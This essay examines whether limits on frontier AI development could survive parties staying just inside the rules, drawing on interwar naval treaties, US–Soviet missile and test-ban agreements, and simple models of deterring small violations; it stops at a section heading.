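# Can limits on frontier AI hold when each party gains by staying just inside the rules?

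## Why a party may gain by staying just inside a limit

In arms control, rival states agree to limit weapons, or the means of making them, that each would otherwise build. Some agreements cap numbers or size, some ban tests, and a few ban a whole class of weapon. Negotiators almost always have to draw a line somewhere, and a state that accepts the line remains free to do anything short of it. Researchers have proposed similar agreements for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. No binding international limit on frontier AI development is in force. In November 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking states to begin discussing a framework for AI risk (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

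Any such limit raises an old worry. If a state gains by going right up to the line, and its rivals see this and do the same, the agreement may gradually weaken even though nobody has clearly broken it.

### Five terms

The table illustrates five terms with an everyday example in which two courier firms compete for the same customers and use a highway with a speed limit of 60 miles an hour.

| Term | Meaning | On the highway |
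|---|---|---|
| Violation | An act the agreement forbids, whether or not anyone detects it | Driving at 80 on an empty stretch with no camera |
| Circumvention | Gaining a restricted advantage by a route the text does not cover | Driving at 80 on a private road beside the highway, where no limit applies |
| Marginal compliance | Keeping within a rule, or within what others can prove against one, while taking nearly all the advantage that the rule's authors meant to deny | Holding 59 all day, or 62 where the police radar has an error of three |
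| Latent capability | Lawful materials, skill or equipment that shorten the way to the forbidden thing | Owning a van that can do 130 |
| Breakout | A fast advance, secret or open, from the permitted position to the forbidden one | Driving that van flat out on the night of the year's largest contract |

The terms sometimes overlap. Driving at 62 is a violation, but the police cannot prove it, so it also counts as marginal compliance. The fast van is legal, and its owner may have bought it for the load space. Latent capability is awkward for a competitor because the same purchase fits an innocent plan and a hostile one equally well.

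In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, an arms control agreement in which they gave up nationwide missile defences. Under the treaty, they could place new early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory, facing outward. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk stood seven hundred kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia, and Moscow eventually admitted that it was a violation. Radars of the Pechora type stood up to four hundred kilometres inside the border. In *On Compliance*, the legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993) judge this to be marginal compliance, because it was arguable whether these radars were on the edge of Soviet territory.

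Under the other agreement, known as SALT I, the two sides froze their numbers of land-based intercontinental missile launchers. As Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) point out in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, the text left the quality of missiles largely unrestricted. Each side could therefore circumvent the freeze by improving the missiles it already had to add to its striking power. Large radars, meanwhile, take years to build and a nationwide missile defence cannot work without them, so even a lawful radar gave its owner some latent capability. Neither side attempted breakout, which would have meant surrounding finished radars with interceptors faster than the other side could respond.

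### How an agreement could fail with nobody breaking it

Critics of AI agreements usually start with the risk of cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the common objection that a party could gain so much in the AI race by defecting that no agreement would be stable. A more ambitious version of the argument uses five premises about parties that stay more or less inside the rules, so it doesn't depend on cheating.

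The argument starts from the claim that a state's security depends on its position relative to its rivals, so it can accept a rule that slows everyone but fears one that slows it alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies this to AI, arguing that a party that complies alone may fall behind its rivals and, for certain risks, hardly make anyone safer. States care about more than relative position, though. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses game theory to model a pause between two countries. In the model, both gain from mutual restraint because it lowers the risk of catastrophe for both, but each still has a reason to advance in secret.

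Another reason is that rules limit a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger itself. Inspectors can weigh a warship or estimate the yield of a nuclear test, but they cannot measure how dangerous an AI model is, so most proposals for AI limits use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model. Any proxy leaves some room for a party to increase the danger without changing the measured number.

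Each party then moves up to the limit. Chayes and Chayes quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who held that the very meaning of a legal line is that people may deliberately come as close to it as they can without crossing it. A party that leaves part of its allowance unused gives up an advantage, which is why interwar navies built whole classes of "treaty cruiser" up to the tonnage limit. Honest legal work can have the same effect. When the Reagan administration wanted to test space-based missile defences, it set up a unit in the Defense Department to check each proposed test against the ABM Treaty. Chayes and Chayes say the unit applied its rules conscientiously. The programme continued, staying just short of what the treaty prohibited.

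Those tests also illustrate the premise that rivals cannot tell whether a party is using its full allowance or preparing to break out of the limit. An item usually passed review because it lacked the power or some other feature that a working missile defence component would need. The testers knew about the shortfall, but outsiders could not necessarily observe it, and the administration kept the rules secret. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

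Finally, the Cold War record is mostly evidence against the claim that suspicious rivals respond in kind or leave. American presidents reported a long series of alleged Soviet violations to Congress, including Krasnoyarsk, and no serious move to withdraw from the treaties followed. Chayes and Chayes conclude that American leaders would tolerate marginal lapses as long as the central bargain on missile defence held. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts a case where a party did pull back: Russia suspended its participation in New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty on strategic nuclear arms, and alleged American non-compliance. But it did so in 2023, a year into its full-scale war on Ukraine, and the allegation can hardly have been the whole reason.

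So a party that suspects another won't necessarily leave the agreement, at least when there are only two parties and both still want the main bargain. A larger group may be less patient. The argument also has an earlier gap, because it assumes that a party at the limit is doing some harm.

### When full use does no harm

Full use of an allowance is harmless if the safety margin is wide and the proxy keeps tracking the danger. The safety margin is the distance between the legal limit and the level at which the danger begins. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger begins at 100 units and the limit is 20. Every party can operate at 20, and one of them can creep up to 22, without coming close to the danger. A rival at its limit is also easy to predict. During the Cold War, Pentagon witnesses repeatedly told Congress that they valued arms treaties with Moscow because stable expectations made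 planning possible.

A wide margin also lengthens the response window, the time within which a finding still lets the other parties answer a breakout. Other things being equal, a party that breaks out from 20 needs longer to reach 100 than one that starts from 95. Officials in the Carter administration used a similar idea to decide how much verification, the collection and judgement of evidence on compliance, an arms treaty needed. They called verification adequate if the United States could identify significant evasions in time to respond effectively. By that standard, inspectors can miss many small excesses without putting anyone in danger.

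A limit without a safety margin can fail even when every party complies. Chayes and Chayes note that the parties to the International Whaling Convention complied fully with their quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. Since the parties were already complying, better inspection would not have prevented the crash.

For AI, the harder condition to meet may be that the proxy keeps tracking the danger. As algorithms improve, developers get more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed FLOP cap leaves less margin over time. The response window can also shrink. In Gan's model, computing capacity keeps growing while both countries observe the pause, so a secret advance would take less time late in the pause than at its start. The reply to the instability argument therefore holds if the parties keep revising the limit, but weakens over time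 if they don't.

### Why small oversteps are hard to deter

A party already at the limit may be tempted to go slightly over it. Suppose that under a hypothetical treaty, a party that exceeds the limit by an amount *s*, between 0 and 1, gains *s* and loses 10 if inspectors catch it. Its expected gain is *s* minus 10 times the chance of detection.

Suppose inspectors detect large oversteps more reliably than small ones, so that the chance of detection is *s*². The expected gain is then *s* − 10*s*². It peaks at 0.025 when *s* = 0.05, where the slope, 1 − 20*s*, is zero. At that size, the party has a one in 400 chance of being caught and still gains on average. If the chance of detection is *s* instead, the expected gain is *s* − 10*s* = −9*s*, so an overstep of any size loses on average.

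| Size of step | Expected gain if the chance of detection is *s*² | Expected gain if it is *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.009 | −0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | −0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | −0.20 | −1.80 |

A heavier penalty shrinks the best step over the line but doesn't eliminate it. If the penalty rises from 10 to 100 and the chance of detection stays at *s*², the best step falls to 0.005, because for very small steps the chance of detection shrinks faster than the gain. The party stays put only if the chance of detection rises steeply enough right from the line. With a penalty of 10, that chance must be at least a tenth of the size of the step. Deterrence therefore depends on how well inspectors can detect small violations.

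Small oversteps can add up. If inspectors get used to each one and measure the next from there, a party can move a full unit past the limit in twenty steps of 0.05, with about a 5 percent chance that inspectors notice even one of them. They would be certain to notice a single step of a full unit. Some observers saw this pattern in the Soviet radars, and thought the lack of a US reaction to the Pechora sites contributed to Moscow's decision to put Krasnoyarsk even further inland.

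Sharper inspection near the line also produces false alarms, which are findings of violation against a party that complied. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant member one time in a hundred and the penalty stays at 10, that member loses 0.1 on average, which is four times what the best small overstep gained in the example.

### What a good compliance record shows

All this assumes that states need deterring, and many treaty scholars doubt that they usually do. Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to keep their agreements. They admit that nobody can prove this, since there is no statistical way to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they find the assumption plausible because governments have limited time for decisions, and following a settled rule takes less effort than recalculating its worth every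 month. States also help shape the treaties they sign, and their officials generally feel bound by law.

On this view, most shortfalls come from vague wording, weak administration or the time that large changes take. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption as required. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. Chayes and Chayes recommend help, openness, better ways of settling disputes and a great deal of persuasion. They would reserve coercion for egregious cases and settle for an acceptable level of compliance, much as American police tolerate average speeds perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit on interstate highways.

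Downs and colleagues agree with what they call the managerial school that states generally comply with treaties, but they dispute what follows from it. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt the district's orchestras. She counts wrong notes, finds as few as in a rival district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States similarly choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to be broken, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that the parties promised little.

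One proposed measure of a treaty is its depth of cooperation, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper cooperation is harder to enforce, as a model of tariffs shows. In the model, two states would each charge a tariff of 100 percent without a treaty. Both gain if they cut tariffs together, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The injured state can punish cheating by suspending the treaty. A threat to suspend it for two periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent. But if states value the next period at 95 percent of the present one, even a threat to suspend it permanently cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent.

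The historical evidence fits the model but does not settle the question. SALT II, which the superpowers signed in 1979, called for fewer launchers and bombers but allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The missile and troop reductions at the end of the Cold War went much deeper with no provision for enforcement, which counts against the thesis. Downs and colleagues answer that the political system behind the old Soviet arsenal no longer existed, so nobody can say how far the cuts departed from what Moscow would have done anyway. The answer is fair, but it shows how much their measure depends on guesses about what states would have done without a treaty.

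Chayes and Chayes partly concede the point about selection. They write that when negotiators doubt that the parties will comply, the result may be a looser agreement. They see such an agreement as a start that the parties can build on, and cite the ozone agreements, which went from no substantive obligations in 1985 to an agreed phase-out of the main chemicals in 1990. Downs and colleagues give this example less weight because most of the emissions cuts came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified.

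Both camps also discuss oil pollution from tankers, a case that bears directly on what inspectors can see near a limit. From 1954 governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could measure it, and discharges were many times the legal amount. In 1978 they switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, which shipping authorities could check easily, and compliance came close to 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes attribute the improvement to a standard that was easy to monitor. Downs and colleagues add that authorities could now detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because monitoring and punishment changed together, we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

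If states capped the compute used to train frontier AI above anything developers planned to use, every state would comply, but the cap would change nothing. A cap low enough to leave a wide safety margin would be deep in Downs and colleagues' sense, because the leading states would otherwise go far beyond it, and each would have more to gain by exceeding it. The wide margin would make it harmless for states to use their full allowance, but the agreement would need more enforcement.

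## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936: five navies building up to the limit

Between the world wars, the leading naval powers built warships under agreed limits for almost fifteen years, though some exceeded them. At the end of the First World War, the United States had approved the largest naval expansion in its history and Japan was planning eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers. Britain would normally have outbuilt them both, but the war had left it nearly bankrupt. In November 1921, the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that everyone stop building large warships and scrap many of those they had. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty the following February.

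### What the five powers limited

The main limit was on the total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) lists the limits as 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. This set a ratio of 5:5:3 for the three largest fleets. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the parties stopped building them for ten years. Aircraft carriers had separate tonnage limits.

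Japanese planners had calculated that they needed 70 percent of an opponent's strength to win in their home waters, and the ratio gave them only 60. Japan accepted the ratio after the Americans and British agreed to build no new bases or fortifications across most of the western Pacific. It also insisted on keeping the new battleship *Mutsu*, which schoolchildren had helped to pay for. According to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, the United States could then finish two more battleships and Britain could build two new ones.

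Hughes had wanted similar totals for smaller warships. But Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted it to have, and the dispute grew so heated that the negotiators dropped any limit on the number or combined tonnage of these ships. They limited only the individual ship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, figures based on Britain's existing *Hawkins* class. A navy could build as many such cruisers as it could afford. An AI agreement that capped the compute for each training run, but not the number of runs, would leave a similar gap.

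### Why a ton needed a definition

The treaty used tonnage as a proxy for fighting power. A warship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship and everything on board, so it changes with every load of fuel or ammunition. Measuring every ship with a fixed fraction of its fuel and stores would have solved this, but the Americans objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific. If the 10,000-ton limit had included fuel, a hypothetical American cruiser carrying 2,000 tons of it would have had 8,000 left for hull, engines, guns and armour, while an Italian cruiser that stayed in the Mediterranean with 1,000 tons would have had 9,000.

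The negotiators settled on "standard displacement", the weight of the completed ship with its crew, weapons, ammunition, provisions and fresh water, but without fuel or reserve boiler water. The compromise was reasonably fair, although the American ship still needed a larger hull to hold its fuel. But no ship went to sea in that condition, so a foreign observer who saw a cruiser in harbour had to guess how much fuel it was carrying before he could say whether it was legal.

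### How the ceiling became the normal size

Any new ship above 10,000 tons, or with guns above 8 inches, counted as a capital ship, and hardly any navy could lawfully start one before the end of 1931. So a navy could not build a slightly larger cruiser. It could build a smaller one, but that ship might have to fight a 10,000-ton rival with room for more guns, armour and fuel. Once some navies built to the limit, the others had good reason to follow. The 10,000-ton ship with 8-inch guns became the standard "treaty cruiser", much as some chip makers now design products to fall just below US export thresholds.

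In 1925, the head of the US Navy, Admiral Edward Eberle, recommended building cruisers of this kind, along with longer-range submarines and more carrier aircraft, to make up for the Pacific bases he had lost under the treaty. Congress authorised eight of the cruisers but funded only two. Britain spent more freely. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, notes that the Royal Navy laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the American and Japanese navies combined.

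Other navies looked for weapons the treaty did not limit. At Washington, France had blocked a British attempt to ban submarines, and the conference ended with no limit on them. According to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*, France and Japan took particular advantage of this to compensate for their smaller battle fleets. Building submarines was legal, but it circumvented the treaty by offsetting part of the disadvantage that the ratios had imposed.

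### Closing the gap at Geneva and London

In 1927, the United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva to extend the limits to smaller ships. The Americans proposed applying the battleship ratios to cruisers too, with a limit of about 250,000 tons. Britain still wanted its 70 cruisers but could not afford to build them all at 10,000 tons, so it proposed a second, lighter type of 7,500 tons with 6-inch guns. Even at the lighter weight, 70 cruisers would have come to 525,000 tons, more than double the American figure. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) recounts that the two delegations spent most of the conference talking past each other. Japan wanted a 70 percent ratio, and the conference ended without an agreement.

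The Depression made the governments more willing to compromise. At London in 1930, the three powers divided cruisers by gun size and set a total for each type. They also limited destroyers and submarines. The table shows the allowances from the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, as published on the naval history site NavWeaps.

| Type of ship | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
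|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 18 ships, 180,000 tons | 15 ships, 146,800 tons | 12 ships, 108,400 tons |
| Light cruisers (guns of 6.1 inches or less) | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons |
| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons |

The American heavy cruiser allowance works out at exactly 10,000 tons a ship, the most the rules allowed. Eight years after the Washington treaty, the negotiators assumed that a navy would build each ship up to the limit.

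The London treaty also closed some smaller gaps. The Washington treaty had defined aircraft carriers as ships above 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count toward the carrier total. The London definition covered carriers of any size. But France and Italy stayed out of the new limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and Naval Gazing says both were inventing new kinds of ship between a destroyer and a cruiser. The three powers that accepted the limits had a new rule to design around, because a light cruiser could still weigh 10,000 tons if its guns were small enough.

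### Full use, creative definitions and false figures

Most treaty cruisers were designed to reach the limit without exceeding it. The London treaty listed fifteen American heavy cruisers, built or planned, at a combined 150,000 tons, an average of 10,000 tons each. Britain did much the same with larger ships. It negotiated the right to build two battleships of up to 35,000 tons each and used it to build *Nelson* and its sister.

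The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* depended on a generous reading of the Washington Treaty. The treaty let each party convert two unfinished capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but American designers could not make effective carriers at that weight. Another clause let navies add up to 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against air and submarine attack, and the United States decided that it applied to the conversions too. For almost their whole careers, the Navy listed the two ships at 33,000 tons with a note about the allowance, though they displaced 36,000. This is marginal compliance, because the clause was about rebuilding ships that a navy already had, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether it covered carriers converted from unfinished ships.

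Naval Gazing and its readers list other tricks of the same kind. The US Navy reclassified half of the ammunition space in one class of cruiser as an emergency reserve, so that the ammunition did not count. Some warships had protective compartments meant to hold liquid in battle, and a navy could leave them dry in peacetime to lower the ship's official weight. One navy's interpretation of the treaty could also spread to another. The United States at first thought the treaty barred it from modifying old battleships so that their guns could fire at a higher angle and reach further. Britain disagreed, and the Americans later adopted the British view.

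Japan and Italy went further and gave false figures. True weights are harder to find than declared ones, and the estimates below are approximate because they come from enthusiasts' sites: Naval Gazing for *Lexington*, Weapons and Warfare for the Japanese heavy cruiser *Nachi*, and Military Wiki for the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* and for *Mogami*.

| Ship | Limit or declared figure (tons) | Estimated displacement (tons) | Excess |
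|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington* (United States) | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% |
| *Nachi* (Japan) | 10,000 | 11,250 | 12.5% |
| *Gorizia* (Italy) | 10,000 | 11,683 | 17% |
| *Mogami* (Japan), as designed | 8,500 | 9,500 | 12% |
| *Mogami*, after repairs | 8,500 | 11,200 | 32% |

The Japanese naval staff added heavier torpedo tubes and more living space to *Nachi* during its construction, although the design was already at the treaty limit. The staff calculated that the changes would add 500 metric tons, and went ahead knowing that this would break the limit.

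*Mogami*'s original design was under the 10,000 tons allowed for a light cruiser, so the limit Japan was trying to get around was the one on its total cruiser tonnage. According to Navypedia, a warship reference site, Japan had 50,955 tons of cruisers left to build by the end of 1936, which the naval staff divided into four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450. The allowance would have covered only five ships declared at 9,500 tons each, or four at 11,200. Understating each ship's weight by a modest amount therefore let Japan plan for one or two extra ships.

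The *Mogami* class also had latent capability. The ships carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest allowed on a light cruiser. According to one of Naval Gazing's readers, Japan had made the turret mountings exactly the right size for 8-inch guns. Japan fitted the larger guns in 1939 and 1940, after the treaties had lapsed. It did something similar with the old battlecruiser *Hiei*, which the London Treaty let it keep for training if it removed much of the ship's armour, guns and boilers. Once Japan had left the treaties, it turned *Hiei* back into a warship.

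### What rival navies could see

The treaties had no inspectors. Each government reported the displacement (weight), length, width and draft (depth below the waterline) of its new ships. Other navies checked these figures through sources such as military attachés, intelligence agencies, travellers and spies, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Conclusion*. An overweight ship sits lower in the water, so a navy that lied about weight also had to lie about draft. *Naval Gazing* gives a guess of perhaps 30 percent for the excess weight a navy could hide this way before the cheating became obvious.

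*Mogami* was near the edge of that range, and the British doubted the published figures. Its designers had put so many guns on such a light hull that the ship was unstable, and the welds cracked when the guns fired. The repairs then added weight. But without access to the ship or its plans, the British could not have shown how many tons the figures left out.

Codebreaking helped governments learn what their rivals wanted from a treaty, rather than what a finished ship weighed. In 1921 the Americans read Japanese cables and learned how low a ratio Tokyo would accept, and in 1930 the British read both American and Japanese cables.

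Even an open excess did not necessarily cause alarm. In August 1936, four months before the London limits were due to expire, Japan told the other parties that it would keep more destroyers and submarines than its allowance. The surplus included 15,598 tons of old submarines, equal to nearly 30 percent of Japan's submarine total. Bingham, the American ambassador in London, reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State* that the British did not find the practical consequences very alarming. They asked the Japanese naval attaché to explain the arithmetic.

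### The escalator clause

The parties worried more about powers outside the limits. If France or Italy built large numbers of cruisers, Britain could not respond in kind without breaking its own limits. The London Treaty therefore included an "escalator clause". If a party believed that new construction by a power outside the limits had materially affected its security, it could notify the others, state how much more it needed and why, and then build it. The other parties could then make a proportionate increase in the same category.

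The clause let a party respond to an outsider without leaving the treaty, but it also meant that one outsider's building could raise the limits for every party. If Italian building had led Britain to claim 10 percent more cruisers, the United States and Japan could each have added 10 percent too, even though Italy was no threat to either.

Japan left the talks before the second London treaty was ready in March 1936, and Italy did not sign it. The United States, Britain and France dropped the limits on total tonnage and kept only those on the size and guns of each ship. They rewrote the escalator clause to match, so that if a country outside the treaty built a ship that broke the limits, a party could announce its response, consult the others and, after three months, exceed the limits itself. The treaty lowered the maximum gun for a battleship to 14 inches, but the limit would return to 16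 if any of the five Washington powers had failed to accept the lower figure by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit went back to 16. The limit on battleship size had no such automatic trigger. According to Navy General Board, another naval history site, the parties raised it to 45,000 tons only in 1938, after further negotiation.

The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (text on NavWeaps) let a party depart from its announced building programme if a change in circumstances affected its security. But the parties expected one another to use the full allowance, and they agreed in advance that another member's construction within the limits would not count as such a change. Each party also had to announce its building plans every year and give details of every major ship at least four months before starting it, which gave the others more time to respond.

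### How Japan left

Japan's exit began with a fight inside its own navy. Admiral Kanji Katō had opposed the 60 percent ratio since 1922, and in 1930 he insisted on 70 percent for all smaller warships. The London compromise gave Japan 69.75 percent overall but only a little over 60 percent in heavy cruisers. Because the Americans would build their heavy cruisers slowly, Japan's actual share would stay above 70 percent until 1935. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi argued that Japan could not win an arms race, and he got the treaty approved with the emperor's help. Six weeks later an attacker shot him, and he died months afterward. Katō's supporters gradually pushed the treaty's defenders out of influential navy posts.

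Japan then invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), Japan announced in December 1934 that it would withdraw from all naval limits, giving the two years' notice that the Washington Treaty required. At the next conference, which opened in London a year later, Japan demanded a common upper limit for the three largest navies. Britain and the United States refused, and on 15 January 1936 the Japanese delegation walked out.

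Under the Washington Treaty, one party's notice of termination ended the agreement for all five. A rule like this lets the least satisfied member end an agreement that all the others might want to keep. It makes no difference when there are only two parties, because either one's exit ends the agreement anyway.

The two years' notice gave the other parties time to prepare, but such notice helps only if governments use it. President Roosevelt had already ordered three cruisers, and in 1934 he persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred ships over eight years. Arms Control Wonk nevertheless describes the American reaction to Japan's notice as sluggish.

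### Did the treaties hold back the honest?

Samuel Eliot Morison, the American admiral and historian of the Second World War, argued that the US Navy would have been better prepared if the country had never signed any of the treaties, and he blamed them for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. The Washington Treaty did forbid the United States to fortify its bases there, but nobody knows whether Congress would otherwise have paid for the work.

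His case is weaker on ships. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of the interwar agreements, notes that the American fleet was below its treaty limits, so the limits cannot have directly kept it small. The study does find an indirect drawback, because public support for disarmament had become so strong that rearming was politically difficult. By 1935 the American negotiators could not credibly threaten Japan with a naval race.

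Contrary to Morison, Japanese writers after the war often concluded that Japan had prospered under the limits and might have avoided war if its politicians had stood up to the admirals. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* suggests that without a treaty, Britain, the United States and Japan would have been in a ruinous battleship race by the mid-1920s, and that Japan would have run out of money first and then had to accept a lesser rank or go to war.

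Others doubt such a race would have happened. Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, argued in 1927 that economic circumstances were the real limit on navies. Naval Gazing likewise argues that the American and British governments would not have tolerated another race, and that their fleets would have been about the same size without the treaties. It suggests the limits helped the admirals, who could ask for money to build up to an agreed figure while armies and air forces suffered worse cuts.

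These doubts matter because Downs and colleagues proposed judging a treaty by how far it changes what states would have done anyway. Britain would have scrapped some of its old battleships regardless. But the treaty also halted work on large ships already under construction, and Japan gave up a building plan that its parliament had approved. Dingman reports that historians now generally agree that the treaties reduced defence spending and improved relations, although competition between naval professionals continued. On that evidence, the limits changed what states did in the 1920s, even if the race they prevented might have been smaller than StrategyPage supposes.

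Cheating reduced the benefit of the limits but didn't cancel it. Naval Gazing argues that a nominal 10,000-ton cruiser that really weighs 12,000 tons has a substantial advantage, but is still less dangerous to face than a 20,000-ton cruiser with 10-inch guns. A false declaration has to be believable, so even a limit that a party breaks can restrict how big its ships get.

### Cheating or changed aims?

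Japan left the treaty system even though it had some of the most overweight cruisers. If marginal cheating had ended the system, the honest parties should have been the ones to leave. Dingman does not mention hidden tonnage when explaining the collapse.

The quantities also make cheating an unlikely cause. At 11,200 tons each, the four *Mogami*-class cruisers together exceeded their declared weight by 10,800 tons. The equality that Japan openly demanded would have entitled it to another 210,000 tons of capital ships alone, about twenty times as much, if the other powers had kept their Washington totals.

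Political changes explain more of the failure. The 1968 study concludes that naval limits failed when a signatory put its ambition for empire ahead of saving money. In the 1920s governments believed that cutting arms spending would bring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s they saw spending on warships as a way out of the Depression. Britain and the United States also didn't try very hard to save the system. Both had other plans ready, and neither sent its most senior politicians to the final conference.

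The agreement's own terms also contributed to its collapse. Japan's economy was 18 percent the size of America's, and the treaty allowed it 60 percent as much capital-ship tonnage, far better than it could expect from an unrestricted race. Many Japanese officers still saw the ratio as an insult. Dingman argues that years of bargaining had turned fleet size into a measure of status as well as safety, and EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* also attributes Japan's refusal to renew to its second-class position. The treaty made that position official, and the argument about it resumed at every conference. An AI agreement that gave each country a fixed share of computing power could cause the same resentment, even if every country stayed within its share.

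## US–Soviet limits on nuclear tests and missiles: disputes at the line between two parties

The United States and the Soviet Union bargained as rough equals, so disputes over rank, which had damaged the naval treaties, mattered much less between them. They argued mostly about what the evidence showed and what the treaties meant.

### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 both governments said they wanted to ban all nuclear tests, including those underground. Seismographs could detect an underground explosion, but their readings did not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. They asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three.

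The gap had been wider in 1960, when the Americans suggested 20 inspections and the Soviets offered three, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Moscow withdrew its offer the next year, complaining that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The idea came back in October 1962. In the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, a US negotiator recalls a short talk in which the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Kuznetsov, asked whether two or three inspections would do.

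Suppose seismographs left 70 tremors a year unexplained and inspectors chose at random which sites to visit. A single secret test would have a one in ten chance of being inspected with seven inspections a year, and about a one in 23 chance with three. If a state carried out five secret tests in a year, the chance that inspectors would visit at least one of the test sites would be 42 percent with seven inspections and 20 percent with three. We cannot tell from seismology which of these risks would deter a government.

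Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, as the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records. An article in War on the Rocks describes each government's number as a political judgement about how much leftover uncertainty to accept. Focusing inspections on certain areas could have made that judgement easier. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Wiesner told Kennedy that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kuril Islands and Kamchatka, two small and remote areas. Inspectors sent there would have seen few Soviet secrets, but neither government had turned the idea into a specific proposal.

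The remaining gap looked trivial to some observers. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, an opinion piece from that March, argued that the Americans had tacitly admitted that a few inspections were enough, and that the Soviets had tacitly admitted that a few would do them no harm. The two sides still could not agree on a number, so they left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspections. They then finished the negotiations in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both countries kept testing underground, and the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, found no decline in the number of tests.

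### Choosing 150 kilotons

Eleven years later, on 3 July 1974, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbade underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The treaty used yield as a proxy for the development of large warheads, because a country that cannot test a large warhead at full power has more trouble developing one it can trust.

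The treaty's 150-kiloton limit had little to do with what seismographs could measure. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), one of the negotiators recalls that his delegation left the figure to the two leaders and expected it to fall between 100 and 300. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) describe the American side in *The Politics of Verification*. Fred Iklé, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Before the Soviets could reply, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer because the Defense Secretary insisted on at least 150.

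Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think the 150-kiloton limit was chosen because it disrupted the American weapons programme least. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage, because large explosions in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviets had an isolated test site in the Arctic.

Both countries could test at any size until the limit took effect in April 1976. The Americans used the time to test new warheads at two to seven times the future limit. In 1987 the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory told the Senate that these tests had produced enough data to certify warheads for the MX and Trident II missiles, and that his laboratory normally assumed the Soviets had done the same. Exceeding the limit later was therefore less valuable, because each side believed the other already had the data it needed from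 large tests.

In 1976 the negotiators closed one loophole with a companion treaty that applied the same limit to individual "peaceful" nuclear explosions, used for jobs such as digging canals. Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. The US Senate did not approve the treaties until 1990, but both governments said they were observing them.

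### From ground motion to kilotons

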